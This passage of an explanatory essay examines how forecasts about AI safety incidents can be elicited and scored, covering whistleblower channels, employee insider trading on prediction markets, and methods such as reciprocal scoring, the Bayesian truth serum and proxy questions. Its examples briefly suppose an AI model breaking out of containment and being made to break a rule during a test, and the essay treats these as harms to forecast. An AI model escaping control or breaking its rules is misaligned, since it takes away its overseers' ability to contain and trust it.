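All these arrangements need some cooperation from the developer, whereas a whistleblower can reveal an event the developer is trying to hide. If 20 employees know about an incident and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. With only five employees, it is about 23%. Employees who fear the same punishment don't decide independently, so the real chances could be lower.

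SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

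The EU's AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool for employees, contractors and others with a professional connection to a developer. According to Help Net Security, they can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. This lets officials test a claim, which is harder with a single anonymous letter.

Reports through these channels go to officials, so they may never help resolve a public question. California's attorney general will publish only anonymised information about employees' reports, starting in 2027. An employee who talks to a journalist could settle a question sooner but may lose legal protection. The resolver would also have to decide whether one person's account is enough, which is harder if the developer denies it and nobody else can see the evidence.

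### Employees who bet on what they know

Some employees may bet on a secret instead of reporting it. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Raise Insider Trading Fears* (2026) quotes CNN's observation that some political questions have "knowable answers", unlike election results. Many questions about AI companies are similar, because staff may know a test result, a launch date or a planned announcement weeks before the public does.

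OpenAI fired an employee after an internal investigation found that the person had used confidential information to trade on prediction markets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. OpenAI did not reveal the trades, so outsiders cannot tell whether any concerned safety. Company policy forbids employees to use confidential information in external markets.

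Insider trading on OpenAI-related events may go beyond one person. The analytics firm Unusual Whales identified 77 suspicious positions on these events in 60 accounts. Thirteen new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that the traders were insiders, since some could have spotted public clues or copied other bets.

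Insiders can make a market more accurate. If a share that pays $1 for Yes costs 20 cents, an employee who knows that an announcement is coming tomorrow can buy shares and push the price up, so outsiders learn something before the announcement. This is a fairly strong argument for letting insiders trade on a launch date.

The argument is weaker for hidden incidents. In the earlier example of a 20% forecast for a publicly reported break-out, an employee who knows that the break-out happened, and that the company plans to hide it until after the deadline, can make money by betting No. Such bets push the price toward zero even though the break-out has occurred. A reader who took the price as a measure of safety would wrongly conclude that the danger had fallen.

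The bet also gives the employee a reason to keep quiet. Suppose they buy 10,000 No shares at 80 cents each. They make $2,000 if the incident stays secret and lose $8,000 if it becomes public. An employee who had bet Yes would gain from leaking the incident, and one with influence over a test could change its result to win a bet on it.

Traders without inside information may leave the market if they expect to lose to insiders. There would then be fewer people to correct the price when insiders have no private information, which is most of the time for questions about distant disasters.

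Platforms try to catch insiders by looking for unusual trades. Polymarket's transactions are public because it runs on a blockchain, although accounts don't show their owners' names. Kalshi, a US exchange, reported suspicious trading to the federal regulator. One trader, an employee of the YouTube creator MrBeast, was suspended and fined more than $20,000. *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) reports the argument of Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, that transparent trading helps expose insiders, though he has a commercial interest in that view. Surveillance is probably better at catching large bets placed hours before a launch than a $300 bet that an employee places through a friend.

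Question writers can reduce the temptation to bet on inside information by barring the company's staff and limiting the size of bets. Play money removes most of the profit, though some people will still cheat for a place on a leaderboard. A developer can also run a private market for its own employees, which uses their knowledge without letting them take money from outsiders, but the developer could then keep the forecast secret as well as the event.

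### Markets on harmful events

Supporters of markets on disasters argue that traders who can profit from finding a mistake will search harder than survey respondents do. People may see a sudden price rise as a warning while there is still time to act. Companies at risk of a cyberattack could also insure themselves by buying shares that pay out if it happens.

One objection is that someone could profit from the market by causing harm. If a share that pays $1 after an incident costs 5 cents, $10,000 buys shares that would pay $200,000, provided that enough people sell at that price. Supporters reply that someone able to cause a major disaster could already profit by betting against the victim's stock, where far more money is available. This reply is convincing for large disasters at listed companies, but less so for a small incident that an employee or hacker could easily cause, such as making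 a model break a rule during a test.

Prices can also leak dangerous information. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes insider bets as broadcasting military secrets to the world. A market on whether an AI system will find a serious flaw in a particular product could have the same effect. If employees bet on Yes before the manufacturer fixes the flaw, attackers learn that it is worth looking for.

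Whether a market is worth these risks depends on the question. A market on yearly cybercrime losses is relatively safe, because no trader can easily change the total and a criminal would learn little of use from the price. A real-money market on an attack against a named hospital is much harder to justify, since one person could cause the event and the hospital would gain little from a price set by a few traders. A panel of experts paid a fixed amount can forecast the same attack without giving anyone a financial stake in whether it happens.

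## Scoring forecasts when the answer is never known

A confidential resolver can settle some questions about hidden events, but only if the developer cooperates. Otherwise, nobody may ever learn whether a company hid an incident last year. Questions about severe AI harm by 2050 will eventually have answers, but too late to reward careful work today. Lehmann (2024) explains in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that people who can collect a reward only if a global catastrophe doesn't happen have an incentive to put its probability at zero.

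Researchers have designed methods that reward forecasters based on other people's answers instead of the outcome. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of these methods and found "limited and generally weak" evidence that they make people more truthful.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose splitting people with strong forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person's prize depends on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to research the question honestly, their best guess at that median is also their best guess at the truth. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a newsletter post, describes the most accurate answer as a *Schelling point*, an answer that people settle on when they have to match one another without talking.

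Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can settle on an inaccurate answer. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They can guess zero, find 100 million with a quick search, or calculate 500 million with serious modelling. Any of these answers is stable once all three choose it, because anyone who switches alone loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and expect their own modelling to give the same number, 500 million is the only stable answer. The method therefore depends on forecasters believing that at least some of the others are making a serious estimate.

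In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would soon have answers. They had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They offered five $100 prizes to each of three randomly chosen groups and used a different basis for awarding them in each group. The table gives median errors relative to the random-draw group's average, and lower is better.

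| Basis for the prizes | Error in central forecast | Error across the whole range | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Closeness to superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |

Both accuracy prizes improved the central forecasts by about the same amount. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on the second measure, but that measure is hard to interpret because it adds up the squared distances between the outcome and five points in a person's range, which penalises people for honestly stating a wide range.

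The test was also easier than real use. Lehmann notes that participants were predicting superforecasters instead of people like themselves, and probably trusted the superforecasters more than themselves. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, which gave them a reason to be accurate. Neither team has that incentive when the answer is never known.

A second study, in August 2020, was closer to real use. Two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with and without 13 policies and policy bundles. The teams ranked the policies by lives saved in 2020 in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings. Nobody can check those rankings directly, because the policies were hypothetical, but the teams' forecasts of total deaths were too low. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the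 official count was about 379,000. For 2021 they forecast 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died that year by late September. The 2020 result was near their 75th percentile, so that error was not unusual, but neither error was apparent from the teams' agreement.

Forecasters can game the method. Friends on opposite teams can agree on a number, and someone who thinks the other team is too optimistic scores best by copying its optimism. In an anonymous survey after the second study, seven of 19 respondents admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, although the average difference was only 15%.

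The prize can also lead people to leave out private information. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find the same evidence. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that none of them finds it is 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰), and whoever finds it can tell their team. This argument applies to published articles but not to company secrets. An employee who saw an incident that their company hid knows the other team has almost certainly not heard of it, so they will do best by forecasting as if it had never happened.

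### The Bayesian truth serum

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is designed to make an unpopular answer worth giving. Each respondent answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

answer score = ln(actual share / geometric mean of predicted shares)

Respondents also receive a score for their predictions. If xₖ is the actual share who gave answer k and yₖ is one person's prediction of it, that score is

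prediction score = Σ xₖ ln(yₖ / xₖ)

It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose 100 AI safety researchers answer the question "Did a serious unreported incident occur at a leading developer this year?" Thirty say Yes, and each of them predicts that 40% will say Yes. Seventy say No, and each predicts 15%. The geometric mean of the predictions is 20.1% for Yes and 76.6% for No, so the answer scores are

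Yes: ln(0.30 / 0.201) ≈ +0.40

No: ln(0.70 / 0.766) ≈ −0.09

The prediction scores are about −0.02 for those who said Yes and −0.07 for those who said No, so Yes still comes out ahead.

Respondents don't know these results when they answer. They use their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so people who believe Yes expect more Yes answers than the rest of the group does. The next table shows the answer scores each side would expect if its prediction of the shares were right.

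| Respondent's belief | Expected score for saying Yes | Expected score for saying No |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.59 | −0.21 |
| No | −0.15 | +0.05 |

Both sides expect to do best by telling the truth. This assumes that the others are honest and that everyone started with the same beliefs and differs only in the evidence they have seen. The group also has to be large enough that one person's answer barely changes the shares.

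A coordinated group can raise its scores by lying. Suppose ten researchers who believe No secretly agree to say Yes. They expect 15 honest Yes answers, so their ten will raise the Yes share to 25%, while the average prediction stays at about 17%. Their expected answer score rises from +0.05 to +0.36.

Experiments provide little evidence about the formula itself. Lehmann found that most only told participants that honesty would earn the most, which he calls the "intimidation method". In one, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, and 47% when they also received this assurance. People who really had to donate gave 44%. The assurance may have produced the whole effect, since participants never learned how the scoring worked. Another experiment left out the assurance and showed participants their scores, and they claimed to recognise fewer made-up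 names as it went on. Both experiments asked people about themselves rather than for forecasts. When researchers used the intimidation method for American football forecasts, participants who considered themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media experts.

### Peer prediction and self-resolving markets

*Peer prediction* requires only one answer from each person. The organiser converts that answer into a forecast of what another person will say and scores the forecast. Suppose two reviewers each read the log of an agent test and label it "serious" or "harmless". The organiser knows from past reviews that the second reviewer has a 60% chance of choosing "serious" if the first did, and a 10% chance if the first chose "harmless". The organiser therefore treats a reviewer who chooses "serious" as having forecast a 60% chance that the other will too.

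If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer who finds a log serious can expect a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.24 for reporting it as serious and 0.49 for calling it harmless. For a log that seems harmless, the expected scores are 0.09 for an honest report and 0.34 for a lie. But if both reviewers call every log harmless without reading it, each scores 0.01, much better than the 0.12 that honest reviewers average when a fifth of logs look serious.

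According to Lehmann, players in an experiment by Gao and colleagues soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, while people paid a flat fee were more honest. The experiment made cheating easy, since participants played repeatedly and could see what each combination of answers would pay. Finding the truth also took no effort, so the experiment could not show whether payment would make people work harder.

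Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters answer one after another, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After every forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, an average of ten people take part. The last forecast then stands in for the outcome. The final few people get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid for improving on the forecast before theirs. If the last forecast is r, and someone changes the forecast from q₀ to q, their payment is proportional to

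r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

Someone who raises the forecast from 20% to 35% gains about 0.10 if the final forecast is 40% and loses about 0.09 if it is 15%. Repeating the previous forecast scores zero, so forecasters aren't rewarded for copying it without thought.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is a stable strategy if forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs and each bring independent evidence. The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecast, so they should know the most. Forecasters of AI incidents often lack independent evidence because many of them rely on the same news article. Someone could also plant a false rumour early, bet on it and profit if later forecasters believed it.

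Evidence from real markets is scarce. In one market, people bet on whether psychology experiments would replicate. The replications took too long, so the organisers paid out at the final prices. Lehmann reports that no participating psychologist objected. But they had traded in the belief that real results would decide the payout, so this doesn't show how people behave when they know there will be no results.

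### A later vote by experts

Another option is to forecast how a named panel will vote on a set date. The result of the vote will be known, so platforms can use ordinary proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. However, they are then forecasting the panel's opinion. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer hid a serious incident. If it did, there is a 50% chance that the panel will find enough evidence to vote Yes. If it did not, there is a 5% chance that the panel will wrongly vote Yes. The right forecast of a Yes vote is 18.5% (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05).

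Panel members who have made forecasts can vote to make those forecasts look accurate. One vote hardly matters among 300 people but could decide the result in a panel of nine. The panel's membership can also change before the vote, so the rules should specify who will be eligible to vote.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 23% figure for rapid AI progress came from a question of this kind. Respondents predicted how the panel's votes would split at the end of 2030 among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Murphy and colleagues described the figure in the first version of their report, from November 2025, as "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. They changed that wording after critics objected.

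The critics were right. If respondents reported the share they expected on average, 23% is the probability that a randomly chosen panellist will pick "rapid", but we can't infer from it the probability that most panellists will. For example, an expert who is sure the vote will split 45%, 32% and 23% should answer 23% for rapid, even though they think it has no chance of coming first.

The report's summary also described the 28% average for the slow scenario as the chance that progress would plateau near current levels. But a panellist can choose a scenario as the closest of three without thinking it describes the world well, so even a correct forecast of the vote doesn't give the chance of a plateau.

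The error matters if a reader uses the 23% figure to combine the panel's median forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, which were 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow. If the reader gives rapid progress a 23% chance and treats every other case as slow, the overall risk is about 3.8%. If experts saw only a 5% chance of rapid progress, the same calculation would give 2.4%. The panel could avoid the ambiguity by also asking for the probability that "rapid" will receive the most votes.

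### Proxy questions

Proxy questions can also stand in for hidden events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a developer had a serious incident this year and hid it. A possible proxy is whether the developer suspends its agent tests without explanation in the next six months. The forecaster puts the chance of a suspension at 50% if there was an incident and 10% if there wasn't, which makes the overall chance 22%. By Bayes' rule,

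P(incident, given a suspension) = (0.3 × 0.5) / 0.22 ≈ 68%

P(incident, given no suspension) = (0.3 × 0.5) / 0.78 ≈ 19%

The average change in belief is 0.22 × 38 + 0.78 × 11, or about 17 percentage points. If the proxy were instead whether the developer publishes a new safety policy, with a 90% chance after an incident and 80% otherwise, the average change would be only about four points, because developers usually publish such policies even without an incident.

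Even the better proxy is a weak test of who was right about the incident. A second forecaster who agrees about both conditional probabilities, but gives the incident only a 10% chance, should forecast a suspension at 14%. If the suspension happens, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 22 to 14, or about 1.6 to 1. It would take several independent proxies to show clearly who was right. The test also works only if their conditional probabilities are right, which nobody can check if the incidents stay hidden.

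Forecasters can be rewarded for an honest proxy forecast because the proxy has a real outcome, but nothing rewards an honest answer about the hidden event. *Choice-matching* tries to reward both. Everyone answers both questions, and part of each person's reward is the average proxy score of those who gave the same answer about the hidden event. Suppose people who believe there was an incident forecast a 22% chance of a suspension, and the others forecast 14%. Someone who believes there was an incident thinks 22% is the better forecast, so they expect a higher reward if they answer honestly about the incident.

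A proxy question works only if participants see it as linked to the original question in the way the organiser intended. A study in Warsaw used spending on reforestation as a proxy for how much people would pay for solar panels. Lehmann reports that only 54% of participants thought that people who valued one would also value the other, and 25% thought the opposite.

The company can also game a proxy. If it knows that outsiders treat an unexplained suspension as a sign of an incident, it can keep some harmless tests running or invent a routine reason for stopping.

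### Agreement and accuracy

The main objection to scoring people against one another is that it rewards agreement, which isn't the same as accuracy. Suppose everyone on the other team puts the chance of a disaster at 10%, and one forecaster has good evidence that it is 1%. If the penalty is the squared distance from the other team's median, the forecaster gets a penalty of 0.0081 for honestly reporting 1% and none for reporting 10%. If the outcome is known and 1% was the correct probability, the Brier penalty is on average 0.0081 lower for reporting 1% than for reporting 10%.

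Experts in AI safety are especially likely to make the same mistakes, because they read the same papers and often know one another. In the 2025 biorisk study, reciprocal scoring would have given the best scores to experts who shared the majority's mistake about when AI would match a top team of virologists.

Supporters can reply that the methods at least make people think before they answer. An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee supports this. Participants had to identify which of two boxes was the "true" one, and could do extra unpaid tasks to draw marbles from it as clues. Those whose rewards depended on other people's answers did more tasks than those paid a flat fee, but fewer than those rewarded for being right. Doing more tasks made participants' answers more accurate.

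This is a good argument for using such methods to elicit considered beliefs, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are right. In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues argue that even modest gains in information, confined to the next one to five years, would be worth many lives, but this assumes the gains are real. If a panel's shared error led a government to drop a useful safeguard, the high stakes would also make the error more harmful.

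Researchers can test the methods on questions whose answers become known. Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues found that scoring people against a combined forecast improved their accuracy on low-probability events about as much as the Brier score did. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* applies the idea to language models, scoring each model's forecasts against an adjusted average of other models' forecasts. These scores correlated strongly with scores based on real outcomes. The results are encouraging for questions on which forecasters are well informed, but forecasters may know almost nothing about hidden incidents.

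### Matching the method to the question

The choice of method should depend mainly on who holds the relevant evidence.

| Method | Defensible for | Unsuitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | The chance of a severe event by 2050, or the effect of a proposed safety law | Whether a company hid an incident |
| Bayesian truth serum | A large anonymous survey asking employees whether they have seen an unreported incident | A small panel, or a question that needs an exact probability |
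| Peer prediction | Labels for test logs that several reviewers read separately | Reviewers who can coordinate their answers |
| Self-resolving market | Low-stakes trials on distant questions, with traders who have different sources | Rumours that everyone read in the same place |
| Expert vote | Whether public events amount to "rapid" progress or a "serious" incident | Facts that the experts will never see |
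| Proxy question | A hidden event that tends to leave public traces | A catastrophe with no agreed warning signs |

Organisers should avoid all these substitutes if they can check even a few answers. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still makes honesty the best strategy when a forecast has only some chance of being checked. Suppose a developer has ten confidential test results and lets an auditor reveal one at random. People who forecast all ten can expect a tenth of the usual reward for each, and they still do best by stating their true beliefs. The auditor must choose the result after the forecasts are in, and the developer must have no say in the choice. Otherwise, forecasters will adjust their answers to the results they expect the developer to reveal.
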